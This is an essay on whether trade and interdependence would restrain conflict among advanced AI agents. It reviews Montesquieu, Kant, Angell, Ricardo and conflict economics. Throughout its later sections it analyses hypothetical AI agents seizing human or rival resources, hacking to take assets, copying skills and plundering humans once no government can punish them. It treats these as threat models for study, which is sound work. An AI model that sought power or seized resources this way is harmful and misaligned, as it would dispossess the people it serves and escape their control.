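# Doux commerce and interdependence as restraints on conflict among AI agents

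## The claim that trade prevents war

Doux commerce is the thesis that trade makes peoples gentler and more peaceful. *Doux* is French for gentle, and historians link the idea above all with Montesquieu, the French jurist who published *The Spirit of the Laws* in 1748. Political scientists and economists now test a narrower version, called the commercial peace, which holds that more trade between two states makes war between them less likely. The belief still has defenders in international institutions. The United Nations University, in *Trade Not Troops*, describes the World Trade Organization, which sets and enforces trade rules, as "one of the world's most consequential peace-building mechanisms".

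The same reasoning gives some hope about advanced AI. If several powerful AI systems one day controlled their own resources, and each needed what the others produced, each would have a reason not to attack the others, whatever its goals or morals. How reassuring this is depends on exactly what the old argument claimed, and its proponents conflated several reasons for expecting peace.

### Montesquieu, Kant and Angell

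In Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu (1748) called it almost a general rule that commerce and *mœurs douces*, gentle manners or morals, occur together. He never used the phrase "doux commerce". He thought that trade spreads knowledge of how other peoples live, and that prejudice weakens as people compare those ways with their own. He also made an argument about interests: "Two nations which trade together make themselves reciprocally dependent." If one has an interest in buying, the other has an interest in selling. This second argument does not depend on a change in manners, so if it is right, it applies even to nations that detest each other.

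Montesquieu had reservations that later admirers tend to leave out. He wrote that commerce unites nations but does not unite individuals in the same way, and that where the trading spirit rules, people do even the smallest kindnesses for money. Céline Spector, writing in an online dictionary of Montesquieu's thought, notes that he described England, his model of a trading nation, as jealous of its rivals' prosperity and so strict with foreign merchants that it might seem to negotiate only with enemies. She also notes that he advised countries with nothing to sell to stay out of world trade, because they would only grow poorer in it. The Fraser Institute's *Montesquieu on Commerce* credits trade with teaching Europe's states moderation at home and towards one another, but adds that they did not behave this way in Africa and the New World. Europeans traded across the Atlantic too, and it did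 not make them gentle towards people they could overpower.

Immanuel Kant took the argument from interest further in 1795. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* he held that the spirit of commerce is incompatible with war and sooner or later prevails in every state. He reasoned that money is perhaps the most dependable of a state's powers, so states promote peace "without any moral urge". A few pages earlier he had claimed that even a race of devils could organize a state, provided they were intelligent, because good institutions can set selfish inclinations against one another. But the devils live under a constitution with coercive laws, and trading states are under no such laws, so the two passages together do not imply that clever, selfish beings will keep the peace.

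In a footnote, Kant also asked what would happen to people on treeless Arctic coasts, who depended on driftwood, once those living upriver used all the wood themselves. He answered that, if nature compels them to peace, the upriver people will bring wood and exchange it for the products of sea animals. In this example peace comes before trade, and the coastal people have something to sell. Kant claimed only that all this gives us grounds to work towards peace, not that it lets us predict the future.

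By the early twentieth century the argument had taken a financial form. Norman Angell, an English-born writer worried by the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany, wrote *The Great Illusion* (1909) to show "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". He argued that modern wealth rests on credit and commercial contract. A conqueror who confiscates property wrecks the credit its value depends on, and because finance crosses borders, this also damages the conqueror's own economy. A conqueror who respects property gains nothing, because the owners keep their wealth. Angell wrote that when Germany annexed Alsace, no individual German received a single mark's worth of Alsatian property. As a further rough sign that military strength brought little economic security, he noted that investors paid 96 for Belgium's three per cent bonds and only 82 for Germany's.

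Norman Angell thought peace depended on people generally realizing that conquest does not pay, and he wrote *The Great Illusion* to persuade them. People often cite the First World War, which began five years after the book first appeared, as a refutation, but Angell had not predicted peace. His argument is weaker when applied to AI because it covers only wealth that theft destroys. A conqueror cannot seize a banking system's reputation, but mines, power stations and computer chips keep working under a new owner.

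### Four ways trade might restrain violence

The most familiar argument is that war interrupts trade, so a state that trades more has more to lose by fighting. Economists say that trade raises the opportunity cost of war, meaning everything a party gives up by fighting instead of staying at peace. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, separates two premises of this argument. War must disrupt trade, and the disruption must be large enough to matter beside the deaths and destruction that war causes anyway. The second premise is far from obvious. Thoenig knows of only one attempt to measure it, a study of the two world wars, which found that lost trade raised the cost of the Second World War by about a third.

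Thoenig also points out that if talks fail and war comes, the gains from trade are lost. A cautious government will therefore want to spread its purchases among many suppliers, which weakens the dependence that discouraged war. Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, raised a different difficulty. If trade makes both sides less willing to fight, an aggressor may expect its target to give way, and so may start more crises. The deterrent effect of losing these gains thus depends on comparative advantage, which determines whether there are gains to lose, and self-sufficiency, which determines whether they last. It also depends on asymmetric dependence, where one side would lose much more than the other, and on the parties' expectations about future trade.

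Trade may also offer a cheaper way to get goods. A state that can buy grain or oil has less reason to conquer the land that yields them. Monteiro and Debs (2018) summarize this common view in *An Economic Theory of War*: trade "obviates the need for territorial conquest". People often merge this effect with lost gains, but one can be strong where the other is weak. A country that can buy oil from twenty sellers at the same price has no need to invade any of them, which is the effect of cheap purchase. But it would also lose very little by a war with any one of them, so lost gains hardly restrain it. Thoenig's simulations give some support to this distinction. For plausible values, dependence on imports from a particular rival tends to pacify relations with that rival, while dependence on imports from many countries tends to destabilize them. Seizure, which means taking another agent's resources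 by force, theft or intrusion instead of paying for them, tests cheap purchase. So does copyable knowledge, since a buyer who can copy a product once need not come back for more.

Trade may also prevent war by changing people's character, which was Montesquieu's claim about manners. On this account, trade alters what people want, or at least how they try to get it. Spector traces part of the effect to bargaining, in which each party must consider the other's interests, whereas a warrior need not consider the enemy's. The economist Albert Hirschman later wrote the history of this hope that interests would tame passions. The political version for states is that trade can strengthen the domestic groups that profit from open borders until the state's own aims change. Whether this channel works for AI agents depends on whether they have passions that trade could calm.

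The last channel is information. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) starts from the view that states often fight because neither knows how much the other would endure, and each has a reason to bluff. Threats are easy to make, so they prove little. A state with trade and investment ties can show that it is serious by damaging those ties and accepting the loss, and both sides may then find a settlement without fighting. Gartzke and colleagues concluded that this does more for peace than the fear of losing economic benefits, which they thought would typically fail to stop military disputes. Their claim depends on the theory of bargaining, in particular on what rivals can learn about each other and whether they can trust each other to keep a deal.

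AI might strengthen this last channel even without trade. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions that advanced AI could supply information and help monitor arms control agreements. Rivals that could verify each other's strength and intentions directly would have less need to signal them by sacrificing trade.

### What interdependence means

Interdependence, in a stricter sense than everyday usage, is a relation in which each side would lose something it cannot easily replace if exchange stopped. In *Interdependence and power*, Baldwin (1980) illustrates it with Angell's story of two men in a leaky boat, far from shore in a heavy sea. One has to row and the other has to bail, and if either stops, both drown. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder. The bailer replies that the rower would then drown as well, so neither can use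 force against the other. They may dislike the arrangement and would be glad to be out of it, but they stay in it because every available alternative is worse.

In the 1970s, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished two things that "interdependence" had come to mean. A party is sensitive if a change on the other side hurts it, and vulnerable if it cannot adjust to that change without great hardship. Suppose one person rows a leaking boat while another bails, and the boat then gets a pump. The rower is still sensitive to what the bailer does, because he gets wet when the bailer slackens. But he can switch on the pump, so he is no longer vulnerable, and his threat to throw the bailer overboard becomes credible. If the bailer cannot row, he is as vulnerable as before.

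Baldwin objected that many scholars had begun to define interdependence as sensitivity, when the older meaning, and the one relevant to power, was vulnerability. He took the connection with economics from an earlier work by Hirschman. A country's gain from trade and its dependence on trade are the same quantity, which is how much worse off it would be if trade stopped. The volume of trade is therefore a poor measure of dependence. Two countries may trade a great deal and be able to stop tomorrow with little harm, while a third may import one small component that it can neither make nor do without.

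Vulnerability does not necessarily make states peaceful. Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* describes the realist view that interdependence is simply another word for vulnerability, which states may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets they need. Liberals and realists agree that interdependence makes states vulnerable, but they disagree about whether states will accept that vulnerability or try to end it.

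### AI agents and the three doubts

Here, an AI agent is an AI system, or a group of copies acting as one, that controls resources and pursues goals over time. A system that manages a company's money for a year is an agent, but a chatbot that answers a single query is not. Ten thousand copies working to one plan count as one agent, much as a state counts as one party to a war. If anything, the copies are more unified than a state, which contains factions.

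Several powerful agents of this kind might coexist because competing companies and governments train separate systems, and their customers use those systems for different ends. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect that agents faithful to their users would cooperate on some matters and compete on others, as the users themselves do. They suggest that AI could help settle disputes by searching a wider range of possible solutions or by mediating, but warn that delegating to AI could make conflict arise faster and on a larger scale. None of this would apply if one system gained such a large lead that no rival could oppose it, an outcome called a singleton.

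Today's AI agents are vulnerable because they depend on others, but they depend mostly on people and only in small part on one another. Human operators start them, pay for them and can switch them off. They run on chips from a small number of factories, in data centres that human crews build, power and repair. Agents belonging to bitter competitors often rely on the same suppliers, so an attack on a rival's supply chain would frequently damage the attacker's own.

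One reason to doubt that trade would prevent war among more advanced agents is that they might be self-sufficient, able to survive, reproduce and grow without exchange with anyone else. No modern state can come close to this without severe loss, but an agent that could run its own mines, factories and power plants might. Very unequal partners might also have nothing to offer each other. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models an economy of humans and AI agents in which the much more powerful agents bring no economic benefit to the weaker ones in any equilibrium.

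An agent might also be strong enough, or skilled enough at breaking into computers, to take what it wants for less than the price of buying it. Montesquieu thought that movable wealth protected merchants from grasping rulers, but a thief may be able to move wealth held as data just as easily as its owner can.

The remaining feature, which has no close parallel among nations, is that AI agents can copy themselves and may be able to combine. The forum post *AGI and war* describes a hypothetical US conquest of Mexico in a world where AI systems do most of the work. The United States would take the natural resources and run more copies of its own systems in place of the old population, and so keep most of what it used to gain from trade. Agents can also transfer knowledge as files, so the receiver never needs to buy it twice. Two agents might even merge into one that pursues an agreed combination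 of their goals, which would end both trade and conflict between them.

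## Comparative advantage and the option it leaves out

People who expect superintelligent AI to trade with weaker agents rather than attack them often rely on a theorem that the English economist David Ricardo published in 1817. Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The theorem is correct and applies to AI agents as much as to countries. But it only compares trading with not trading, and a strong enough agent could instead take what it wants.

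### Why both sides gain

In Ricardo's example, a quantity of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal, while a quantity of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labour for both goods, which economists call an absolute advantage. If each country makes one unit of each good for itself, they use 390 men in total. If England makes two units of cloth and Portugal makes two of wine, they produce the same total with 360.

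Deardorff (1998), in *Benefits and Costs of Following Comparative Advantage*, explains that the saving comes from comparing the cost of a good with the cost of other goods in the same country, then comparing that ratio between countries. A unit of wine costs England 1.2 units of cloth, because the same workers could have made that much cloth instead. It costs Portugal only about 0.9. Portugal therefore has a comparative advantage in wine and England has one in cloth, even though Portugal is better at making cloth.

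The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies this to a much more unequal pair. A human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. To make a video, the human gives up one hamburger and the AI gives up four. Suppose the human makes a video and sells it to the AI for two hamburgers. The human now has two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI has a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

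The same result holds for other numbers. Suppose the human needs *h* joules to make a hamburger and *v* to make a video, and the AI needs *H* and *V*. If *v/h* is less than *V/H*, they can trade at any exchange rate *p*, in hamburgers per video, that lies between the two ratios. The human spends *v* joules on a video and receives *p* hamburgers, which would have taken *ph* joules to make, more than *v*. The AI spends *pH* joules on the hamburgers and receives a video that would have taken it *V* joules, more than *pH*. Both save energy. Only the ratios matter, so if the AI became a million times more efficient at both tasks, the human could still trade it videos for two hamburgers each, though the AI would save only a hundred-thousandth of a joule per video.

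### What the proof takes for granted

Each side in this proof can refuse to trade and go back to making both goods itself. The forum post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a case where Portugal has lost that option because England's dictator has conquered it. The dictator should still make each country specialise, since that produces more, but the Portuguese may receive none of the extra output because they can no longer refuse bad terms. Comparative advantage therefore determines who should make what, but not who receives the gains when one side cannot refuse to trade.

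The proof also assumes that each side keeps its property. In the hamburger example, the AI saves 10 joules by buying a video, but if it took the 10,000 joules that the human spends on that video, it could make 500. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an AI facing a human who makes a hundred videos a day, in a world that lasts one day, would try to grab the energy even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. That threshold is too low if a failed attempt ends the trade. The AI would then be risking a certain saving of 1,000 joules for a chance at a million, so it would need at least a one in a thousand chance of success, which still gives the human very little protection. The post's conclusion seems right to me only in the sense that the AI will prefer to trade if guarantees already protect the human, and trade itself adds hardly any protection.

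Dealing with the human must also take little energy. The AI would spend 20 joules making its own video, and it must give the human at least one hamburger, which takes it 5 joules to make, so it saves at most 15 joules per video. A human body uses about that much in a seventh of a second. If ordering the video, waiting for it and checking it takes the AI more than 15 joules, it will make its own. One reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compared this to a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Most adults would decline, even though the toddler has a lower opportunity cost than any adult.

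Ricardo's countries had fixed numbers of workers, and neither could turn the other's food and land into more workers of its own. An AI might be able to do this, and it would then compare a human with whatever it could build and run on the resources the human uses. The human could lose out even if the AI respected property rights, because the AI could outbid people for land and energy.

### Ants, sunlight and horses

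People often mix up three claims when arguing about whether superintelligent AI would trade with humans: that trade would be profitable, that it would pay humans enough to live on, and that the AI would gain more by trading than by seizing what humans have. Ricardo's proof supports only the first.

A common objection to the hope that AIs would trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that people would have good reason to trade with them. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so a colony might work for roughly $5 of sugar. From the rate at which meat ants strip a carcass, Grace estimates that such a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria floor every day. It could also clean the insides of pipes, which is much harder for people. Force would obtain almost none of this work, since killing the ants would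 yield only dirt and a few crumbs. Grace concludes that humans don't trade with ants because we cannot communicate with them, whereas an AI could communicate with us.

I think Grace is right that power alone does not rule out trade, but communication is only one of the conditions for it. The ants would also have to keep their bargains, and people would have to be unable to build a machine that did the same work for less. Ants meet that last condition for now because they can do things that no machine does as cheaply. Grace grants that humans will arguably lose this advantage over AI at some point, though she expects people to keep some niche uses for a while.

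*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers whether a superintelligence would seize resources instead of trading for them. Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's theorem and illustrates it with two countries that trade hotdogs for buns and both work fewer hours as a result. He then asks whether an AI that could capture all the Sun's light would leave Earth its share, which is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay unless he wants something in return and cannot get it more cheaply elsewhere. The theorem does not imply that people could use $77 worth of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could produce with it.

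This argument is sound for an AI that can take the sunlight with little effort or risk and does not care about the people who need it. Yudkowsky can assume both conditions, since he is answering the claim that AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. But the two conditions are separate, and the first would often be false against a rival that can fight back.

Yudkowsky also points out that Europeans did not find it most profitable to trade with Native Americans and leave them their land. One answer is that the two groups did trade on a large scale, despite a great difference in power. Colonists bought furs and deerskins, Massachusetts at times accepted wampum (shell beads) as legal currency, and tribes sold large tracts of land. But this trade did not prevent the colonists from taking most of the land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that Europe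 could grow richer by trading peacefully and richer still by taking the land, and that a period in which one group respects another's ownership may not last.

Horses illustrate why trade may not pay enough to live on. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) notes that the theorem seems to imply that everyone has useful work, yet the tractor and the car made most horses redundant. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains this with a worked example. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre means giving up 5 ton-miles of haulage if the horse does it and 10 if the tractor does, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough can give one to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles.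 But the horse needs food, a stable and someone to look after it. If hauling 10 ton-miles earns less than a day's upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

For centuries, horses remained in demand despite predictions that they would not. A horse can pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road, so some observers expected canals to reduce the need for horses, but the demand for transport grew. After the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from twenty-nine to one, yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because goods had to reach the stations. Then engines improved until they could do nearly everything a horse did, and by 1960 the American horse population was 85 per cent below its peak. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper feed did not prevent the decline.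 Yudkowsky's image of horses going to glue factories is a little misleading, since federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 6 per cent of the horses and mules that left American farms in 1940.

Several economists and bloggers think people are in a better position than horses were. *AGI will not make labor worthless* gives three reasons: engines were near-perfect substitutes for horses, but AI is not one for people; people can use new technology to become more productive; and people own the AI and will spend part of the proceeds on one another's work. The last reason doesn't apply to an AI agent that controls its own resources.

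Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* offers a more careful defence. Suppose an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value an hour and a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it as a doctor wastes $1,000, and the human should see the patient. This works as long as AI is limited by a shortage of something that people do not need, such as chips. If the only scarce input is energy, which both need, demand from AI could raise its price until people could not afford to eat. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* also relies on scarce computing power, and reports a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate the worker. If that cost falls far enough, wages fall below subsistence even though people still have a comparative advantage in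 something.

### A model in which the strong never buy from the weak

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* is more pessimistic about profit itself. In its model, weaker agents gain nothing from much stronger ones, even though nobody uses force. A fixed sum of money circulates among the agents. Each agent permanently sets the fraction of its money it will spend with each other agent and the fraction it will spend on its own production. A dollar spent with a given seller always yields the same utility, or satisfaction. An agent's payoff is its long-run average utility per round, which depends on both what its dollars buy and how many dollars it ends up holding.

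Suppose agent A gets *a* units of utility from a dollar spent on its own production and *b* from a dollar spent with agent B. If B spends everything with A and A buys nothing from B, A ends up with all the money and receives *a* per round. If A instead buys everything from B, the money passes back and forth, A holds half of it on average, and A receives *b*/2. So A buys only if *b* is at least 2*a*. If B spends only part of its money with A, *b* must be larger still. The same holds for B. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own choices. The only equilibrium has no trade unless each agent gets at least twice as much utility from a dollar spent with the other as from a dollar spent on its own production.

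This forgoes large gains. If each agent valued the other's goods at 1.9 times its own, a full exchange would leave both 90 per cent better off than they would be alone. But either could do slightly better still by keeping the other's money instead of spending it, so neither buys.

The result about strong and weak agents assumes there are two of each, and that a dollar spent with a strong seller always yields more than a dollar spent with a weak one, whoever the buyer is. The strong agents then never buy from the weak, so any money a weak agent spent with the strong would never come back. In every equilibrium, each group trades only within itself.

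The model's result depends mostly on its fixed prices. In the hamburger example, the human is worse at everything but still finds a buyer by selling videos cheaply enough. A weak seller in the model cannot do this, because a dollar always buys less from it than from a strong seller. The hoarding problem also depends on permanent spending shares and on counting only the long run, so the benefit to an agent of running down its savings to buy something wonderful is not counted. Two agents that swapped a video directly for hamburgers would have no money to hoard. The paper leaves specific products, discounting of the future and a growing money supply to later work. I would therefore put little weight on it as a forecast that humans and AI agents will have nothing to sell each other. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that agents that would both gain from trade may fail to start trading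 if each has to rely on the other to keep buying.

### Two AI agents

Suppose now that both traders are AI agents, and that both need 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. Each can make four hamburgers with the energy it needs for one video, so no price benefits both. This remains true if they become more capable, as long as they stay alike. If the second agent needs 21 joules for a video, both can gain by trading at about 4.1 hamburgers per video, but each saves only half a joule on something that would take it more than 20 to make itself.

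Deardorff remarks that it would take an incredible coincidence for two countries to have the same cost ratios for everything. Countries differ in climate, schooling and much else, but AI agents that run similar software on similar chips could have much closer cost ratios, particularly if they copy one another's skills. They might still have reason to trade. The textbook chapter *The Ricardian Theory of Comparative Advantage* lists differences in resources and economies of scale among the causes of trade, alongside differences in technology. One agent may control sunny land and another a lithium deposit, or two identical agents may specialise by each building one very large factory instead of two smaller ones. How long these reasons to specialise would last depends on how self-sufficient the agents could become.

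Whether trade beats seizure depends on absolute advantage, which doesn't matter in Ricardo's theorem. If one agent is at least as good as its partner at making everything, it could take the partner's energy, make everything the two of them made together, and keep it all. So if seizure took no resources and carried no risk, trade could be the better choice only when the partner was better at something.

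Suppose two agents each have 100 joules and want equal numbers of hamburgers and videos. The first needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, and the second needs 20 and 5. Alone, each can make four of each good. If they specialise and trade one for one, each gets ten of each. If the first seized the second's energy without any losses, it would have 200 joules and could make only eight of each, so it does better by trading. But if both agents needed 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, trade would leave the first with four of each, and seizure would give it eight.

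*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* notes that hardly any nation is better than another at everything, and that most of a nation's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which a conqueror cannot easily use. This may be part of why rich nations seldom find it worthwhile to conquer one another. An AI agent's skills may be easier to take over because they are largely software. If the first agent copied the second's way of making videos, it could make ten of each good from its own 100 joules without trading. If it then seized the second agent's energy, it could make twenty of each.

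## When taking is cheaper than trading

An agent strong enough to take another's assets can compare its expected gains from attacking and from trading. Attacking yields its chance of winning times the assets' value after the fight, minus its losses from fighting. Continuing to trade yields the gains from trade in this period and every later one. Economists weight later gains by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a gain's value once for each period of delay. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 values 100 next period as highly as 95 now.

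Suppose the assets are worth 100, and an agent that attacked would win nine times out of ten, at a cost of 10 whether it won or lost. Trade brings the agent 2 a period, which at a discount factor of 0.95 adds up to 2/(1 − 0.95), or 40. If the fight would destroy a fifth of the assets, attacking is worth 0.9 × 80 − 10 = 62, and the agent attacks. If it would destroy three fifths, attacking is worth 0.9 × 40 − 10 = 26, and the agent trades. The two options are equally good when the fight destroys four ninths. If trade brought 4 a period, it would be worth 80, and the agent would trade in both cases.

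In the example so far, a failed attacker loses only the 10 it spent on fighting. Suppose that it would also lose 100 of its own assets, and that the fight would destroy a fifth of the victim's. An evenly matched attacker would then expect to lose 20 by attacking, so it would stay at peace even without trade. An attacker with more than an 83 per cent chance of winning would attack despite the trade. Trade prevents an attack only when the chance of winning is between about 61 and 83 per cent.

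Patience can make an agent prefer attack to trade. Both trade and captured assets pay off over time, but the cost of fighting comes all at once. Suppose the assets are worth 100 to a patient agent because they yield 5 a period, and the fight would again destroy a fifth of them. An impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would value the assets at only 25. Attacking would be worth 8 to it and trading 10, so it would trade where the patient agent would attack.

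### Where the chance of winning comes from

Economists long paid little attention to the choice between trading and taking by force, and built their theory mostly on trade. Skaperdas (2003), in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, complained that the person in the textbooks, though self-interested, "will not take what he wants by force". The founders of the subject had considered both options. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, quote Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that self-interested action may be called contract if those it affects consent, and war if they don't.

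Economists who model conflict need a formula for who wins, called a contest success function. In the most common version, two agents with forces *X* and *Y* fight, and the first wins with probability *X*ᵐ/(*X*ᵐ + *Y*ᵐ). The exponent *m* measures decisiveness, which is how much an edge in force raises the chance of winning. An agent with twice its rival's force wins 59 per cent of the time if *m* is a half, 67 per cent if *m* is 1 and 89 per cent if *m* is 3. Skaperdas and Vaidya also describe a version in which one side has a built-in advantage, such as better technology or terrain. If *m* is 1 and the advantage gives that side a nine in ten chance of winning when forces are equal, the other side needs nine times as much force to reach even odds. An AI agent that is very good at breaking into computers could have this kind of advantage.

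Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, use this formula to work out how much agents will arm. Two identical agents divide their resources between making goods and making weapons, and the winner takes all the goods. Each puts a fraction *m*/(*m* + 1) of its resources into weapons, and neither gains an edge because both arm equally. When *m* is 1, each spends half its resources on weapons and expects half of what it would have had if they could have trusted each other to disarm.

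When agents differ in productivity, the one that is worse at producing has a comparative advantage in taking, a possibility Ricardo's theorem doesn't allow for. Suppose two agents each have 120 units of resources, and the first makes four goods from each unit while the second makes one. With *m* at 1, the first puts 50 units into weapons and the second puts in 100, because the second gives up fewer goods for each unit it diverts from production. Together they make 300 goods. The second wins two times out of three, so it expects 200 goods and the first expects 100. If property were secure, the first would have 480 and the second 120, so conflict gains the second 80 goods on average and loses the first 380.

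A poorer agent can also catch up with a richer one. If two agents are equally productive but one has 120 units of resources and the other 80, Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula gives each of them 50 goods on average. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. But with *m* at 1, a side with less than a third of its rival's resources puts everything into weapons and still cannot catch up. This calculation assumes that neither side has a built-in advantage.

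Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, analyzed such a standoff as anarchy, a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. He concluded that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. If either condition fails, it dissolves into formless disorder or a hierarchy.

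It is hard to say whether AI agents would meet the first condition. An agent that finds a flaw in widely used software can attack every machine that runs it, so a small lead in skill might win a great deal. But the flaw loses most of its value once defenders repair it. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas surveyed the field, they knew of no one who had estimated a contest success function from data, even for ordinary wars. The choice of formula also matters, because success might depend on the difference between two sides' efforts instead of their ratio, as Hirshleifer had earlier pointed out. If it depends on the ratio, even the smallest force is sure to beat an unarmed opponent, so no agent can safely disarm, whereas the unarmed side keeps some chance if it depends on the difference.

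*Swords or Plowshares* (Grossman and Kim 1995) separates weapons for attack from fortifications, which earlier models had usually combined as "guns". It considers a possible equilibrium in which nobody builds offensive weapons and all property is fully secure. The idea is that if strong fortifications take few enough resources to build, nobody can profit by attacking. This peace does not depend on trade, so it could hold between agents that had nothing to sell each other. For AI agents, fortifications would include secure software and spare copies in several places.

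Arming also affects whether agents trade at all. Garfinkel and Skaperdas let each agent make a substitute for the traded good that is inferior but cannot be stolen. If *m* is 1, trading under arms leaves each agent with half the value of its resources, so an agent that can get more than that alone will stop trading. In the resulting equilibrium, neither agent has weapons or any trade to lose. Historically, traders armed themselves where the gains from exchange were large enough. The Vikings, the Venetians and the English and Dutch East India companies all traded and fought, and the companies often did both in the same places.

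Trade can also increase the incentive to fight. In another of their models, two countries contest some land, and each divides its labour between weapons and production. If land and labour matter equally in production and neither country can trade abroad, each puts a third of its labour into weapons. If both can trade land or its products on a world market where land is worth twice what it was without trade, each puts in two thirds and consumes about 12 per cent less than it did without trade. In later work with colleagues, Garfinkel and Skaperdas found that openness to trade eases conflict for countries that import goods made from contested resources and intensifies it for countries that export them. AI agents that disputed a lithium deposit would likewise have more reason to fight over it if they could sell the lithium to everyone else.

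### Why a much stronger agent might leave something

In these models both sides can fight. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc. He goes through four situations, each worse for people than the one before.

In the mildest case, a government can still punish theft, for instance with fines or by cutting off electricity, computing power or internet access. The superintelligence would gain most by stealing and getting away with it, less by buying the zinc, and least by stealing and being punished. So it buys if it expects to be punished. People will punish a theft only if punishing it hurts them less than the theft does, so they may put up with small thefts. Today's AI agents are in roughly this position, since their operators and the law can both act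 against them.

Now suppose no government can punish a superintelligence, but several exist, each controls its own area, and people can move their zinc production between areas. A superintelligence can steal everything, after which people leave, or it can skim, taking little enough that they stay. Let *S* be the proceeds of a full theft, *T* the proceeds of skimming in each period, and *s* what it can still get in each period after a full theft. With a discount factor δ, skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). It skims if δ is at least (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

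If *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1, the threshold discount factor is 6/9, or about 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.9, skimming is worth 40 and stealing 19. At 0.5, skimming is worth 8 and stealing 11. Thompson's argument requires a rival that takes less than a full thief would, because otherwise people would gain nothing by moving. He suggests that a rival might take less because it wants less zinc or is kinder.

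If people have nowhere to go, the same condition applies for a different reason. The superintelligence effectively owns everything they will ever make, and if it takes too much, they will make less. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure autocrat taxes subjects instead of plundering them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Because restraint depends on this patience, he warns against a proposal from some safety researchers to build AI systems that care only about the short term. Such systems might be less inclined to seek power, but a powerful one would be more inclined to plunder. He adds that a patient ruler might bind itself to a fixed tax, because people who trusted the limit would produce more.

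The superintelligence doesn't trade in either of these situations. Thompson ranks its payoff from buying zinc below its payoff from taking what is left after a full theft. People keep part of what they make and get nothing for the rest. Thompson accepts that slavery would fit the same logic, with the owner supplying food, healthcare and schooling whenever they raised output enough. If his argument holds, it is a reason to expect humans to survive under a ruler that has no use for commerce.

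Trade returns in Thompson's bleakest situation, in which the superintelligence has one chance to take what people have and no stake in their future. People respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the superintelligence wants more, it has to pay before they produce it. It will do so if its discount factor is at least the value to it of ignoring people divided by the value of buying from them. If ignoring them is worth 3 and buying is worth 5, the threshold is 0.6. Thompson adapts this from work by the economist Peter Leeson on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* also mentions it as an example of credit working without a state. The arrangement requires that people be free to refuse to work. A superintelligence that could force them to produce, as Thompson's remarks on slavery allow, would not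 need to pay in advance.

Thompson is right that power and indifference do not by themselves imply total plunder. But in all his situations the superintelligence wants zinc that people produce, and wherever it can't be punished, it holds back only because it wants what they will produce later. He defends this assumption in a footnote with comparative advantage. However, the superintelligence might get more from the land and energy that people use by devoting them to machines instead, as happened when machines replaced horses.

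In the formula, this possibility changes *s*. Thompson assumes that income falls after a full theft because people flee or lose heart. If the thief can run the mines itself, income might not fall. Raising *s* from 1 to 5 in the example moves the threshold to 6/5. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so even the most patient superintelligence would take everything.

Thompson also briefly discusses a self-sufficient superintelligence. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that if its activities harmed people as a side effect, as pollution does, people could pay it to stop. But they would have to offer something it wants and cannot take, and an agent that needs nothing from people may be hard to pay.

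Patience can also have the opposite effect between equals, making them more willing to fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe two evenly matched rivals that contest a resource in each of two periods. If they settle, each gets half in both periods but has to arm both times. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes whatever survives in both periods and, with its rival gone, never needs to arm again. With *m* at 1 and no discounting, both prefer war if more than 80 per cent of the resource would survive it. If the second period counts for only half as much, the threshold rises to about 86 per cent, so they settle more readily. The result depends on the rivals being unable to make a lasting deal on arms, a kind of failure which bargaining theory studies.

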